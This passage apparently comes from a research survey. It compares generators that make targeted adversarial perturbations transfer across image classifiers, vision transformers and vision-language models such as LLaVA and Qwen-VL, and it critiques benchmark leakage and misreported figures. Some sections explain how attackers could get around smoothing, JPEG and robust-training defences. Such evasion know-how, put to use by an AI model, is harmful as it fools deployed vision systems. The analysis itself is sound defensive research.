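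Even the two adversarially trained networks were trained against weak attacks, which took a single gradient step. Sun and colleagues tested the same adversarially trained Inception-v3 with ResNet-50 as the surrogate and 200 known classes. GAKer succeeded 35.7% of the time against it and 34.3% against the ordinary Inception-v3, while C-GSP succeeded 29.2% and 24.1% of the time, respectively. This kind of adversarial training apparently gave no protection against either generator.

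### Smoothing during training

C-GSP's Gaussian filter was meant for attacking adversarially trained models. Suppose the filter replaces each pixel's change with half its own value plus a quarter of each neighbour's. If a row of changes alternates between +16 and −16, every value becomes 8 − 4 − 4 = 0, while a run of +16s stays at 16. The filter therefore erases fine detail and keeps broad shapes, and C-GSP's generator learns to produce those shapes.

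Yang and colleagues tested three ensemble-adversarially trained networks, an Inception-ResNet-v2 and two versions of Inception-v3. The two versions trained with the help of two and three external models, according to *Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition*. Average success was:

| Generator | Inception-v3 surrogate | ResNet-152 surrogate |
|---|---|---|
| CD-AP | 1.6% | 14.3% |
| CD-AP, filter added after training | 5.1% | 5.8% |
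| C-GSP, filter used in training | 36.4% | 31.2% |

Filtering after training helps CD-AP with one surrogate and hurts it with the other. But in an untargeted test, the same filter brings CD-AP within a point of C-GSP on two of the three networks. The filtered perturbation can still make a network misclassify an image, but seldom as the target class. C-GSP and CD-AP differ in other ways too, so smoothing may not explain the whole gap.

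These results also cast doubt on CGNC's lead over C-GSP. On the adversarially trained Inception-ResNet-v2, Yang and colleagues report 32.2% and 29.9% for C-GSP with the two surrogates, while Fang and colleagues report 18.0% and 16.0%. CGNC's scores of 22.5% and 26.7% fall between the two sets. Fang and colleagues may have trained their copy of C-GSP without the filter, but they don't say. Dual-Flow beats both generators on this network with either set of C-GSP figures.

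### Adversarial training against a stated budget

A stronger form of adversarial training searches for the most harmful change within a fixed budget ρ at every training step, and then updates the classifier to withstand it:

$$\min_{\phi}\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|\le\rho}\mathrm{CE}\big(f_\phi(x+\delta),\,y\big)\Big]$$

Here f is the classifier being defended, φ its weights and y the photograph's true label. The budget can limit the largest change to any pixel (the ℓ∞ norm) or the perturbation's overall Euclidean length (ℓ2). Gonçalves and colleagues attacked a ResNet-50 of each kind, along with the stylised and AugMix versions. The results below are for DenseNet-121 as the surrogate and the 800 unseen classes, so they are lower throughout than known-class scores:

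| Version of ResNet-50 | GAKer | CD-MTA |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 23.10% | 44.11% |
| Stylised and ordinary images | 19.35% | 35.51% |
| AugMix | 15.20% | 29.78% |
| Stylised images only | 4.12% | 21.91% |
| Adversarial training, ℓ2 | 0.13% | 13.72% |
| Adversarial training, ℓ∞ | 0.00% | 0.56% |

With the other two surrogates, CD-MTA reaches 0.15% and 0.30% on the ℓ∞ version. The architecture is the same in every row, so the protection comes from the training. The ℓ∞ version probably does best because its training limits perturbations by the same norm as the attack. An ℓ∞ attack at ε = 16 can have an ℓ2 length of about 24 (with pixel values from 0 to 1), and ℓ2 training on ImageNet usually uses budgets of 5 or less. Gonçalves and colleagues don't state the budgets for these two networks.

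The C-GSP, CGNC, GAKer and Dual-Flow papers report known-class results only on the weaker defences, so it is unclear how often attacks with known classes would succeed here. On the ordinary ResNet-50, GAKer succeeds about three times as often with known classes as with unseen ones (70.3% and 23.1%). If the same ratio held for CD-MTA on the ℓ∞ version, its success rate with known classes would still be below 2%. But the ratio may not hold, and Dual-Flow might do better because its success rate falls less on the other robust networks.

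Untargeted attacks give some further evidence that strong defences work. *Boosting Generative Adversarial Transferability with Self-supervised Vision Transformer Features* (2025) tests BIA, a generator that only has to cause some wrong answer, against eight networks with recent defences. BIA scores between about 5 and 23, and a targeted version would presumably do worse.

This is only partly reassuring. All these generators were trained against ordinary surrogates, and an attacker could train one against a robust classifier instead. Robust training also tends to lower accuracy on unaltered images. Gonçalves and colleagues warn that owners who keep their training data private may feel safe enough to choose a weaker defence.

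### Filtering and compressing the input

An owner can also smooth or compress each image before classifying it, without retraining the classifier. Fang and colleagues tested three smoothing filters and JPEG compression with DenseNet-121 as the victim:

| Processing | CGNC, Inception-v3 | CGNC, ResNet-152 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 62.98% | 85.66% |
| JPEG, quality 90 | 61.94% | 82.94% |
| JPEG, quality 70 | 58.35% | 77.38% |
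| Median filter | 55.35% | 79.84% |
| Averaging filter | 45.94% | 69.25% |
| Gaussian filter | 43.03% | 64.44% |

JPEG compression offers little protection, and even the Gaussian filter leaves CGNC with at least two-thirds of its success rate. C-GSP scores lower than CGNC under all these defences. It also keeps no more of its success rate than CGNC does under the Gaussian filter, although training with such a filter should have prepared it. This is another hint that Fang and colleagues' copy of C-GSP lacked the filter.

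*Dual-Flow* reports success rates under Gaussian smoothing of 52.99% for its own method and 28.27% for CGNC, with Inception-v3 as the surrogate and the same victim. CGNC's own paper reports a rate 15 points higher for CGNC, so the two tests probably used filters of different strengths. In *Dual-Flow*'s test, its own method retains 64% of its unfiltered success rate and CGNC retains 45%.

All of these tests use generators that were not trained against the specific defence. An attacker who expects a Gaussian filter can put it into the training loop, as C-GSP does. JPEG is harder to include because it rounds numbers, which blocks gradients, but the attacker can substitute a smooth approximation.

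### Vision transformers

A vision transformer cuts the image into patches and lets them exchange information through attention, while the usual surrogates are convolutional. Fang and colleagues tested six transformer-based victims with ResNet-152 as the surrogate:

| Victim | C-GSP | CGNC |
|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | 11.78% | 19.46% |
| TNT-S | 31.00% | 48.40% |
| CaiT-S/24 | 32.00% | 54.56% |
| LeViT-256 | 37.85% | 57.53% |
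| Visformer-S | 36.60% | 58.70% |
| DeiT-B | 35.58% | 59.90% |

CGNC averages 49.8% here and 58.4% on convolutional victims, so a different architecture gives only modest protection. DeiT-B, the easiest victim to attack, and ViT-B/16, the hardest, have nearly the same architecture and differ mainly in training. DeiT trains only on ImageNet, while ViT usually trains first on a much larger dataset. This fits Yang and colleagues' suggestion that class patterns transfer because classifiers trained on the same data rely on similar features.

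Sun and colleagues' results support the same conclusion. With ResNet-50 as the surrogate and 200 known classes, GAKer succeeds 50.3% of the time on DeiT, 20.8% on ViT and 20.1% on CLIP, which was trained on captioned pictures instead of ImageNet labels. ESMA does better on all three, with 55.5%, 28.0% and 24.1%. Both generators succeed more often on DeiT than on the convolutional Inception-v3.

### Yes-or-no questions to vision-language models

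Sun and colleagues also attacked LLaVA and Qwen-VL, two models that answer questions about images. They asked whether each image contained the target class, and separately whether it contained the original class, using three wordings that required an answer beginning with yes or no. The targeted rate is the share of yes answers about the target, and the denial rate is the share of no answers about the original. With ResNet-50 as the surrogate, the results were:

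| Images | Qwen-VL, target | Qwen-VL, denial | LLaVA, target | LLaVA, denial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered, known classes | 10.33% | 5.15% | 7.42% | 8.43% |
| ESMA, known classes | 70.53% | 50.07% | 66.05% | 33.67% |
| GAKer, known classes | 73.62% | 35.20% | 73.37% | 24.32% |
| Unaltered, unseen classes | 8.15% | 5.77% | 7.02% | 9.03% |
| C-GSP, unseen classes | 12.50% | 24.98% | 13.85% | 20.76% |
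| GAKer, unseen classes | 52.60% | 33.82% | 56.45% | 23.41% |

(The paper's text swaps the two models' figures for unseen classes.) GAKer's yes rates are far above the 7% to 10% for unaltered images, so features of the target do transfer to models that are very different from the surrogate. But the baseline should be somewhat higher, because simply disturbing the image produces some yes answers. C-GSP can't target unseen classes, yet it still raises the yes rate to between 12% and 14%.

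A model can also answer yes without mistaking the image for the target. For known classes, LLaVA answered yes about the target in 73.4% of GAKer's cases and about the original in 75.7%. These shares add up to 149%, so it must have answered yes to both questions in at least 49% of cases. For Qwen-VL, the same calculation gives at least 38%. Unlike a classifier that has to choose one class, a chatbot can report both a dog and a teapot in the same picture. The question also names the target, so a model that answers yes about a teapot might never mention one when describing the image unprompted.

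GAKer doesn't lead on every measure. ESMA makes both models deny the original class more often than GAKer does. With VGG-19 as the surrogate, the single-image attack SU gets more yes answers about unseen classes from LLaVA (46.8%, against 41.6% for GAKer).

Asking a model for an open description is a harder test. Sun and colleagues show a few examples from March 2024 in which GPT-4V described the target instead of the original, but they give no success rate. DarkLLM succeeded in a captioning test on newer models, but its generator was trained against CLIP's image encoders, so the result doesn't show how well one trained against an ImageNet classifier would do. LLaVA and Qwen-VL date from 2023, and newer models may answer differently.

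### Defences that work at test time

Recent defences for CLIP correct or flag altered images at test time. *Contrastive Spectral Rectification* (2026) tests its correction method against targeted attacks that optimise each image for 50 steps, with a budget of 4 out of 255. *Backdoor as Probe* (2026) also tests targeted attacks that optimise each image. Both include a loss that divides the gap between the original and target classes' scores by the spread among the highest scores, so a defence can't defeat it just by rescaling the model's outputs.

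*A Classifier-Agnostic Zero-Shot Adversarial Attack Detection via CLIP* (2026) uses CLIP to detect altered images sent to any classifier, and considers untargeted attacks. Its results may not apply to conditional generators, which usually have a budget of 16 and produce broad patterns that resemble the target. Such patterns could be easier to detect than the faint noise of a single-image attack, but harder to remove without damaging the photograph.

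## Whether attacks reach classes absent from training

If a generator could target classes it never trained on, an attacker would not have to retrain it for each new target. Sun and colleagues tested this on ImageNet, with 200 known classes and 800 unseen ones. The CD-MTA paper reports the same test with the same 200 training classes. It also reports a test of CGNC, which was trained on those 200 classes and then given the names of the other 800.

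### Labels, phrases and pictures

With ResNet-50 as the surrogate, success toward the 800 unseen classes was:

| Model attacked | C-GSP (label) | CGNC (phrase) | GAKer (picture) | CD-MTA (picture) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 (white-box) | 0.05% | 2.45% | 41.69% | 63.31% |
| ResNet-152 | 0.14% | 1.66% | 23.05% | 56.90% |
| VGG-19 | 0.15% | 1.84% | 26.02% | 33.40% |
| DenseNet-121 | 0.06% | 2.09% | 23.80% | 34.64% |
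| EfficientNet | 0.04% | 1.03% | 13.40% | 48.17% |
| GoogLeNet | 0.06% | 1.14% | 11.49% | 18.86% |
| Inception-v3 | 0.04% | 0.42% | 5.85% | 7.04% |
| ViT | 0.05% | 0.34% | 1.44% | 8.87% |
| DeiT | 0.06% | 0.23% | 4.99% | 15.09% |
| Black-box average | 0.08% | 1.09% | 13.76% | 27.87% |

(The CGNC and CD-MTA figures are from the May 2025 version of the CD-MTA paper.)

C-GSP scores close to both the 0.02% for unaltered photographs and the 0.125% ceiling for any generator with arbitrary labels for 800 unseen classes.

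CGNC's 2.45% on the surrogate is about 20 times that ceiling, so the generator does get some information, though very little, from a phrase for a class it never trained on. The average may come from a handful of classes. If attacks toward 20 of the 800 classes always worked and the rest never did, the rate would be 2.5%. CGNC's attacks toward unseen classes mostly fail even on the surrogate, so poor transfer isn't the problem here.

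The two generators that receive a picture, CD-MTA and GAKer, do far better. CD-MTA's black-box average is twice GAKer's, but its lead ranges from 35 points on EfficientNet to 1 point on Inception-v3. With DenseNet-121 as the surrogate, CD-MTA averages 28.6% and GAKer 13.8%; with VGG-19, they average 19.1% and 6.8%. The CD-MTA paper appears to copy GAKer's scores from the GAKer paper wherever both tested the same model. GAKer's test drew target pictures from ten clear ones per class, while CD-MTA's drew them at random, so the comparison probably favours GAKer slightly.

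Both papers misreport some of GAKer's results. In their text, Sun and colleagues describe 41.69% as GAKer's black-box result on VGG-19, but that is its white-box result on ResNet-50. The VGG-19 result is 26.02%. The CD-MTA paper, in its results for VGG-19 as the surrogate, lists GAKer at 2.28% on ViT and 10.20% on DeiT. Those are GAKer's score on CLIP and its average over all eight models in its own test. Correcting the ViT and DeiT scores to 0.51% and 2.55% lowers GAKer's black-box average with this surrogate from 8.0% to 6.8%.

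### The gap between known and unseen classes

GAKer's average over all eight models in its own test, including the surrogate, is 58.71% for known classes and 16.40% for unseen ones when ResNet-50 is the surrogate. Separating the surrogate from the other seven models shows where the loss occurs:

| Surrogate | White-box, known | White-box, unseen | Black-box, known | Black-box, unseen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
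| ResNet-50 | 96.6% | 41.7% | 53.3% | 12.8% |
| VGG-19 | 97.6% | 43.3% | 16.0% | 5.5% |
| DenseNet-121 | 90.9% | 40.3% | 44.9% | 12.5% |

When GAKer targets classes absent from training, its success rate on the surrogate is 43% to 44% of its rate for known classes, whichever surrogate it trains against. On other models, it is only 24% to 34% of the known-class rate. Attacks aimed at unseen classes therefore succeed less often on the surrogate and also transfer less well to other models. A likely reason for the weaker transfer is that a cruder pattern can be just enough to make the surrogate predict the target class without being clear enough for a different network.

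Success also varies widely between classes. Sun and colleagues report white-box success above 50% for most of the unseen classes. Since the overall rate is 41.69%, the remaining classes must average below 34%. An attacker willing to accept any unseen class as the target could therefore do much better than the average.

The test setup could explain some of the gap between known and unseen classes. The 200 known classes were chosen to be dissimilar, which makes them easier targets, and they had better target pictures. With 200 random classes, GAKer's success rate for known classes on ResNet-152 would be about 67% instead of 83%, still far above the 23% for unseen classes.

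*MAAG* (2025), by researchers at Jishou University, provides a useful check because its test has neither advantage. The researchers chose 300 training classes at random, left 700 for testing, and by default picked target pictures at random for known and unseen classes alike. Their generator, also called MAAG, extracts feature maps f_s from the photograph and f_t from the target picture, and mixes them in a proportion β that it predicts for each pair:

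$$f = (1-\beta)\,f_s+\beta\,f_t$$

If a feature has the value 2 in the photograph and 10 in the target picture, a β of 0.3 mixes them to give 0.7 × 2 + 0.3 × 10 = 4.4. During training, β was mostly between 0.2 and 0.4. A decoder turns the mixed features into an altered image, using attention modules that weight some channels and positions more than others.

With ResNet-50 as the surrogate and a budget of 8 instead of 16, MAAG's success rates were:

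| Model attacked | Known classes | Unseen classes |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 (white-box) | 98.3% | 50.5% |
| DenseNet-121 | 88.5% | 28.4% |
| VGG-16 | 73.5% | 34.3% |
| Inception-v3 | 72.3% | 10.0% |
| Inception-v4 | 64.2% | 8.9% |
| ViT-B | 34.7% | 3.4% |
| RVT | 22.1% | 1.6% |

The six black-box scores average 59.2% for known classes and 14.4% for unseen ones. MAAG's success rate on unseen classes is therefore 24% of its rate on known classes, the same share as GAKer's with this surrogate. The choice of classes and images probably explains only a small part of the gap.

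MAAG's tests of picture choice support this. Replacing a random picture with the one a classifier recognised most confidently raised white-box success on unseen classes from 50.5% to 52.4%, and added less than 2 points on every victim model.

The paper's comparisons with other methods are less reliable. It reports 36.2% white-box success on unseen classes for MAN, Han and colleagues' label-conditioned network, although arbitrary labels for 700 unseen classes should succeed at most 0.14% of the time. It also says that MAN can't generalise to unseen classes without retraining, and doesn't explain how MAN received those targets. The paper's error margins for unseen classes fit 9,000 trials better than the 21,000 it reports. GAKer's white-box score of 42.1% is also surprising, because GAKer's own paper reports about the same score at twice the budget. MAAG's leads over GAKer of 8.4 points on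 the surrogate and 7.2 on VGG-16 suggest that it may well be better on unseen classes, but the comparison needs an independent rerun.

### Why phrases fail although CLIP knows the classes

CLIP's text encoder can easily encode "a photo of a teapot", but CGNC's generator has to turn the resulting vector into a pattern, and it was trained on only 200 such vectors. Cross-entropy loss trains it to produce a good pattern for each of those 200, which it can do by memorising 200 separate patterns, without learning how a vector's position in CLIP's text space relates to what the class looks like.

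A single linear layer shows how little 200 phrases can teach. Suppose the layer multiplies a text vector e of 512 numbers by a matrix W, with starting values W₀. Ignoring weight decay and normalisation, each training step changes W only in the direction of the phrase it trains on. All the changes together affect at most 200 of the 512 dimensions. Split the vector of an unseen class into a part e_∥ that lies within those dimensions and a part e_⊥ at right angles to them. The layer's output is then

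$$eW = e_{\parallel}W + e_{\perp}W_0$$

The second term still uses the random starting values. In a label-conditioned generator, an unseen label's entire contribution comes from these values, while the response to an unseen phrase is partly trained. This matches the test ranking, where CGNC does slightly better than C-GSP. The trained part may be large because all the phrases share the words "a photo of a". But the part that distinguishes a teapot from the 200 known classes may lie mostly in dimensions that training did not affect.

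GAKer learns from much more data: 325 pictures for each of its 200 classes, or 65,000 feature vectors of 2,048 numbers each. Its loss also measures the match with the particular picture, so two pictures of viaducts require slightly different perturbations. With cross-entropy, the same viaduct pattern would work for both. Memorising one pattern per class still lowers GAKer's loss, because pictures of the same class have similar features, but copying from the particular picture lowers it further.

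It is harder to say how much of the difference comes from the loss and how much from the variety of conditions. The Jishou researchers added cross-entropy to MAAG's cosine loss, tried four weights for it, and reported the best results. White-box success on unseen classes fell from 50.5% to 49.8%, and no black-box score fell by more than 0.6 points. So cross-entropy does little harm when the generator also has to match many different pictures. This suggests that the variety of conditions matters more than the loss, although every version kept MAAG's cosine loss.

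CGNC's low scores might also be partly due to its training. The CD-MTA paper states that every method trained on 65,000 image pairs per pass and that CGNC trained for ten passes. That would give each class about 3,250 examples, compared with roughly 60,000 when the original CGNC paper trained it on 200 classes. However, the CD-MTA paper also reports that one pass took 27.7 hours for CGNC and 1.45 hours for CD-MTA. CGNC taking 19 times as long would make more sense if it trained on all of ImageNet. For CGNC's success on known classes, the CD-MTA paper cites the original paper instead of testing its own copy. Testing that copy on known classes would show whether it had learned its 200 targets properly before it failed on the other 800.

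### Where the failed attacks land

CD-MTA's developers tested for memorisation more directly. They generated 40,000 altered images with each method, using only the 800 unseen classes. Among the images that the victim models misclassified, they measured the share assigned to one of the 200 known classes. This share was about 30% for CGNC and GAKer. It was about 20% for random noise, which matches the share of ImageNet classes that are known, and CD-MTA's result was similar. The developers conclude that CGNC and GAKer overfit to their training classes and that CD-MTA doesn't.

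The excess over random noise is good evidence that CGNC and GAKer drift toward known classes, but the drift is modest. Suppose a share m of the misclassified images carry a memorised pattern and always land in a known class, while the rest land there 20% of the time. Then

$$m+0.2\,(1-m)=0.3,\qquad m=0.125$$

Under these assumptions, memorised patterns account for one misclassified image in eight. If a generator simply replaced every unseen target with a known one, and succeeded as often as it does on known classes, the share would be far above 30%. Many of CGNC's perturbations for unseen classes may instead blend several patterns and resemble no single class.

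The test also cannot explain why pictures work better than phrases. CGNC and GAKer have about the same share, but with ResNet-50 as the surrogate, GAKer's black-box success on unseen classes is 13 times CGNC's.

CD-MTA's low share is hard to interpret because the paper doesn't make clear whether successful attacks count as misclassifications. If they do, a better attack automatically has a lower share, since every success lands in an unseen class. For example, if 28% of CD-MTA's misclassified images are successes, the 20% that land in known classes all come from the other 72%, so the share among failed attacks would be 0.20/0.72, or about 28%. The same correction for GAKer, with 14% successes, gives about 35%. CD-MTA's failed attacks would still land in known classes less often than GAKer's, but more often than random noise does.

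An attack that lands in a known class can also be a near miss. If "tiger cat" is known and "tabby cat" is not, an attack aimed at "tabby cat" that ends up as "tiger cat" may have copied the picture fairly well. *MAAG* gives some evidence that near misses are common. When success required only that the unseen target be among the model's top three answers, white-box success rose from 50.5% to 68.2%, and success on VGG-16 rose from 34.3% to 51.0%. The target was therefore in second or third place in more than a third of the white-box failures.

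A stronger test would train the same generator twice, on two different sets of 200 classes, and attack toward classes in neither set. If failed attacks landed in the first set after the first training and in the second set after the second, the training classes would be the cause. Listing which training class each failure landed in would then separate near misses, such as one kind of cat for another, from patterns unrelated to the target.

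According to CD-MTA, the drift comes from matching features from the surrogate's last layers, which are too specialised. MAAG's results on unseen classes don't support this. White-box success was 47.2% with features from the earliest of three ResNet-50 stages, 49.8% with the next and 50.5% with the last. Black-box scores followed the same order, though the two later stages differed by only about a point or less. CD-MTA worked best with features from the middle of the network, so the right layer may depend on the generator's design.

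### More classes or more pictures

If having too few conditions causes memorisation, training on more classes should help. In tests by Sun and colleagues, GAKer seldom reached unseen classes when it was trained on only 10 or 50. Its white-box success on unseen classes was 41.69% in the main test, with 200 training classes, and 49.45% with 500, so about half of the attacks still failed on the surrogate. The two figures cover different sets of unseen classes (800 and 500 respectively).

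The gain may have been small because 500 ImageNet classes still cover only a fraction of what objects can look like. Sun and colleagues consider training on ImageNet-21k, which has about 21,000 classes, but reject the idea because a generator's success rate falls as it serves more known classes. That objection comes from C-GSP, which has to keep a separate pattern for each label. It is weaker for GAKer, which in principle needs only one rule and whose loss would work on images that the surrogate has no label for.

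With a single picture per class, GAKer had as few conditions as CGNC has phrases, and it did worse than with its usual 325 pictures per class, as the memorisation account predicts. Going beyond 325 didn't help, so variety seems useful only while the pictures remain clear. Clear pictures seem to matter more during training than at test time. GAKer's results depended noticeably on the quality of its training pictures, whereas MAAG gained less than 2 points from a better target picture at test time.

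The design of the generator matters more for unseen classes than for known ones. Removing MAAG's attention modules cut its success rate on Inception-v3 from 72.3% to 62.8% for known classes, a drop of about an eighth, and from 10.0% to 4.2% for unseen ones, a drop of more than half. A network can compensate for a weak design by memorising the classes it trains on, but it can't do this for unseen classes because it has only the picture to work from.

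## What counts as an unseen class

The generator never trained on the 800 "unseen" ImageNet classes as targets, but its surrogate had learned them all. "Unseen" can have four meanings, and each matters for a different question:

- The class was never a target while the generator trained. This is enough for an attacker who only wants to avoid retraining the generator.
- The class was never in the surrogate's training data. This matters when the victim's classes are private, because the attacker then has no classifier that has learned them.
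- The class was never in the pretraining of an auxiliary encoder, a separate network such as CLIP that turns the target's name or picture into numbers. If the encoder already knows the class, the generator may only be drawing on that knowledge.
- The class comes from another dataset with other labels. This is closest to attacking a private system, but a new dataset can still show familiar things.

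The victim has to know the class in every case, or it could never give the answer the attacker wants. The published tests meet these conditions as follows:

| Test | Never a generator target | Not in surrogate's training | Not in encoder's pretraining | Other dataset and labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C-GSP, 800 ImageNet classes | Yes | No | No such encoder | No |
| CGNC, 800 ImageNet classes | Yes | No | Very unlikely | No |
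| GAKer, 800 ImageNet classes | Yes | No | No; the surrogate is the encoder | No |
| CD-MTA, 800 ImageNet classes | Yes | No | No such encoder | No |
| CD-MTA, bird species, aircraft and car models | Mostly | Mostly | No such encoder | Yes |
| CD-MTA, CIFAR-10 and STL-10 | Doubtful | No, for most classes | No such encoder | Yes |
| CD-MTA, house-number digits | Yes | Yes | No such encoder | Yes |

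CGNC's entry for the encoder can't be a firm "no", because OpenAI has not released CLIP's training data. But Udandarao, Prabhu and colleagues (2024), in *No "Zero-Shot" Without Exponential Data*, give good reason to doubt that ImageNet classes are new to such models. They counted how often 4,029 concepts, including ImageNet's class names, appear in five public collections of captioned pictures, then tested CLIP models and image generators trained on those collections. Performance on a concept rose roughly with the logarithm of its count, so going from 100 examples to 1,000 helped about as much as from 1,000 to 10,000. They conclude that these models do well on "zero-shot" tests largely because the test concepts were in the training data.

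Stable Diffusion was among the models they tested, so an unseen-class test of 2D-TGAF or Dual-Flow would have the same problem. However, an attack can still fail when the encoder has learned the class, as CGNC's low scores when targeting the 800 classes show.

### The charge of leakage

Gonçalves and colleagues, who developed CD-MTA, argue that earlier work suffers from data leakage, in which information about supposedly unknown classes reaches the attack through the surrogate.

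Gonçalves and colleagues object that GAKer uses the surrogate to turn the target picture into a feature vector during the attack. A surrogate trained on labelled teapots gives them similar vectors, separate from those of pitchers and coffeepots. A surrogate trained without the teapot class might not separate the three. Gonçalves and colleagues believe that this training explains most of GAKer's success on unseen ImageNet classes.

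Information can also leak through the choice of target pictures. Sun and colleagues chose GAKer's target pictures by classification loss, which can be computed only with a classifier that includes the class. An attacker targeting a private class would have to choose them by eye. The effect is probably small, since better target pictures helped MAAG only a little.

The other criticism is of attacks described as "cross-domain", including CD-AP, TTP and CGNC. Fang and colleagues trained CGNC on COCO photographs or comics and attacked images from the same collections. Its success rate toward eight ImageNet classes fell, most of all with comics, but stayed above C-GSP's. Fang and colleagues describe this as a setting in which the attacker knows nothing about the distribution of the victim's training data. But their surrogate was an ImageNet classifier that had learned all eight target classes,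 so only the images were new to the attack.

Gonçalves and colleagues are therefore right about the surrogate, but they overstate the case against CGNC when they say that both TTP and CGNC use all the images of the unknown dataset to learn the target classes. CGNC needs only the name of a target class, and its generator trained on no ImageNet images in this test, although TTP does need photographs of its target.

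### The same objection applied to CD-MTA

On the 800 ImageNet classes, CD-MTA's surrogate had learned every target too. Gonçalves and colleagues write that CD-MTA uses no pretrained information about the target class, but the surrogate shapes every update to the generator. Let θ be the generator's weights, x′ the altered photograph and f_l the surrogate's features at the layer used in the loss. The gradient of the main loss is

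$$\frac{\partial L_{feat}}{\partial\theta}=\frac{\partial L_{feat}}{\partial f_l}\cdot\frac{\partial f_l}{\partial x'}\cdot\frac{\partial x'}{\partial\theta}$$

The middle factor describes how the surrogate's features respond to each pixel. It depends on weights that the surrogate learned from all 1,000 classes, including teapots.

This dependence is weaker than GAKer's. CD-MTA doesn't use the surrogate during an attack, and its training photographs and target pictures all come from the 200 known classes. The surrogate's middle layers also respond largely to textures and parts that many classes share, so they might be much the same if the surrogate hadn't been trained on the other 800 classes. Nobody has measured how much those classes contribute.

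Research on zero-shot learning, in which a classifier has to recognise classes it has no training pictures of, had the same problem. Many methods used features from a ResNet trained on ImageNet, which contained some of the test classes. *Zero-Shot Learning* (2017) compared the usual division of classes with a new one whose test classes were not among ImageNet's 1,000. On AWA1, a set of animal classes, the average accuracy of thirteen methods fell from 69.8% to 53.3%. SAE, the best method under the old division, fell from 80.6% to 53.0% and dropped to ninth place. On CUB, a set of bird species that overlaps less with ImageNet, the average fell by less than 1 point.

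Some of the AWA1 drop may have occurred because the new test classes were harder. Still, the change in ranking is a reason for caution in comparing GAKer with CD-MTA, since leakage may not help both equally.

### Victims trained on other datasets

In another, cleaner test, Gonçalves and colleagues trained the generator on ImageNet against an ImageNet surrogate, then attacked classifiers trained on seven other datasets. CUB, FGVC Aircraft and Stanford Cars are fine-grained, meaning their classes differ in small details. The other four are CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, STL-10 and SVHN, which contains photographed house numbers.

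The ranges below cover three surrogates and, for the fine-grained datasets, three victims each. Chance is 1 divided by the number of classes.

| Dataset | Classes | Chance | CGNC | GAKer | CD-MTA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CUB | 200 | 0.5% | 0.51–0.54% | 0.45–1.55% | 5.91–12.84% |
| FGVC Aircraft | 100 | 1% | 1.71–1.81% | 0.57–1.18% | 5.27–21.11% |
| Stanford Cars | 196 | 0.5% | 0.55–0.58% | 0.16–0.48% | 4.83–18.73% |
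| CIFAR-100 | 100 | 1% | 0.91–1.00% | 0.79–0.94% | 2.92–4.26% |
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 10% | 8.51–9.93% | 3.60–5.00% | 8.95–13.09% |
| STL-10 | 10 | 10% | 9.83–10.36% | 3.90–4.80% | 5.80–6.69% |
| SVHN | 10 | About 10% | 9.81–9.89% | 2.00–2.80% | 15.72–19.26% |

A score below chance doesn't mean that the attack did nothing. The test pairs each photograph with a target from a different class, so a perfect classifier would never assign an unaltered photograph to the target. Now suppose an attack ignores the target picture but makes the victim wrong in a share r of cases. If the targets are spread evenly over the other K − 1 classes, its success rate is

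$$\frac{r}{K-1}$$

With ten classes, an attack that ignores the target picture can't score above 1/9, or 11.1%. If it made an STL-10 classifier wrong 60% of the time, it would score 6.7%, which is as high as CD-MTA's best result there. Gonçalves and colleagues don't report how often the victim classifiers were wrong or how they classified unaltered photographs. The STL-10 scores are therefore no evidence that CD-MTA can choose the class.

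On CIFAR-10, two of CD-MTA's three scores are above the 11.1% limit, by 2.0 and 0.7 points. The third, 8.95%, could come from disruption alone. The SVHN results are clearer, with all three scores at least 4 points above the limit. Class imbalance in SVHN should not inflate these scores, because Gonçalves and colleagues average over classes. Without that averaging, a perturbation that always produced a 1 could score nearly 20% if targets followed the test set's proportions, since about a fifth of the test images are 1s.

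The fine-grained results are much stronger. An attack that ignored the target could score at most 0.5% on CUB, and CD-MTA's lowest score is nearly 12 times that. It averages 9.7% on CUB, 13.6% on Aircraft and 12.1% on Cars across all nine pairs of surrogate and victim models. Most attacks still fail, but the target image clearly influences which class the victim model predicts. Without the loss based on the ImageNet surrogate, no fine-grained score exceeded 0.22%, so CD-MTA depends on ImageNet features even when the labels are new.

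GAKer's results give some support to the leakage charge. With ResNet-50 as the surrogate, its average black-box success falls from 13.8% on unseen ImageNet classes to 1.0% on CUB, while CD-MTA's falls from 27.9% to 9.4%. Another possible reason for the drop is that GAKer's feature vector comes from the end of an ImageNet classifier, which may discard the small differences between bird species. Sun and colleagues say that GAKer's training lets it adapt to classes from other datasets, but their experiments don't test this. With DenseNet-121 as the surrogate, GAKer scores two to three times chance on CUB, so the opposite claim, that earlier methods extract nothing useful from the target input, is also too strong.

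CGNC's scores are close to chance on every dataset except Aircraft, and they look as if they come from a different test. If the targets excluded each photograph's own class, CGNC would have to make the classifier get almost every photograph wrong to score this well without using the target's name. If the targets included that class, an attack with no effect would score exactly 1 in K on average. The second explanation seems more likely, although the paper describes pairs from distinct classes. In that case, CGNC's scores on the ten-class datasets would be too high to compare with those of the other two methods. As printed, CGNC's scores beat CD-MTA's on STL-10 with every surrogate, which contradicts the paper's statement that CD-MTA does significantly better than earlier methods.

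### Familiar things in other datasets

A different dataset can still contain familiar classes. According to TensorFlow's catalogue, every STL-10 image came from labelled ImageNet examples. CUB is a better source of new classes because most of its 200 species have no ImageNet label of their own, but Caltech's page for the dataset warns that some of its images also appear in ImageNet. SVHN's digits are the clearest case of new classes.

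Overlap doesn't explain where CD-MTA succeeds, since CD-MTA does worst relative to chance on STL-10. Image size may matter more. CIFAR-10 images are 32 × 32 pixels, according to Krizhevsky, and CD-MTA processes them at that size after training on 224 × 224 images, so its encoder produces a map of 8 × 8 positions instead of 56 × 56. The weak results on small images could be due to this change as much as to the new classes.

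Inkawhich and colleagues had already shown targeted transfer to labels that the surrogate lacked, although Gonçalves and colleagues say that only untargeted attacks had worked across datasets in this way before their own work. Inkawhich and colleagues grouped 150 ImageNet classes into 30 broader ones, then trained surrogates on 15 of these and victims on the other 15. To make a victim classify an image as "snake", they sent it ordinary photographs, found that it tended to classify lizards as snakes, and pushed the image toward the surrogate's "lizard" features.

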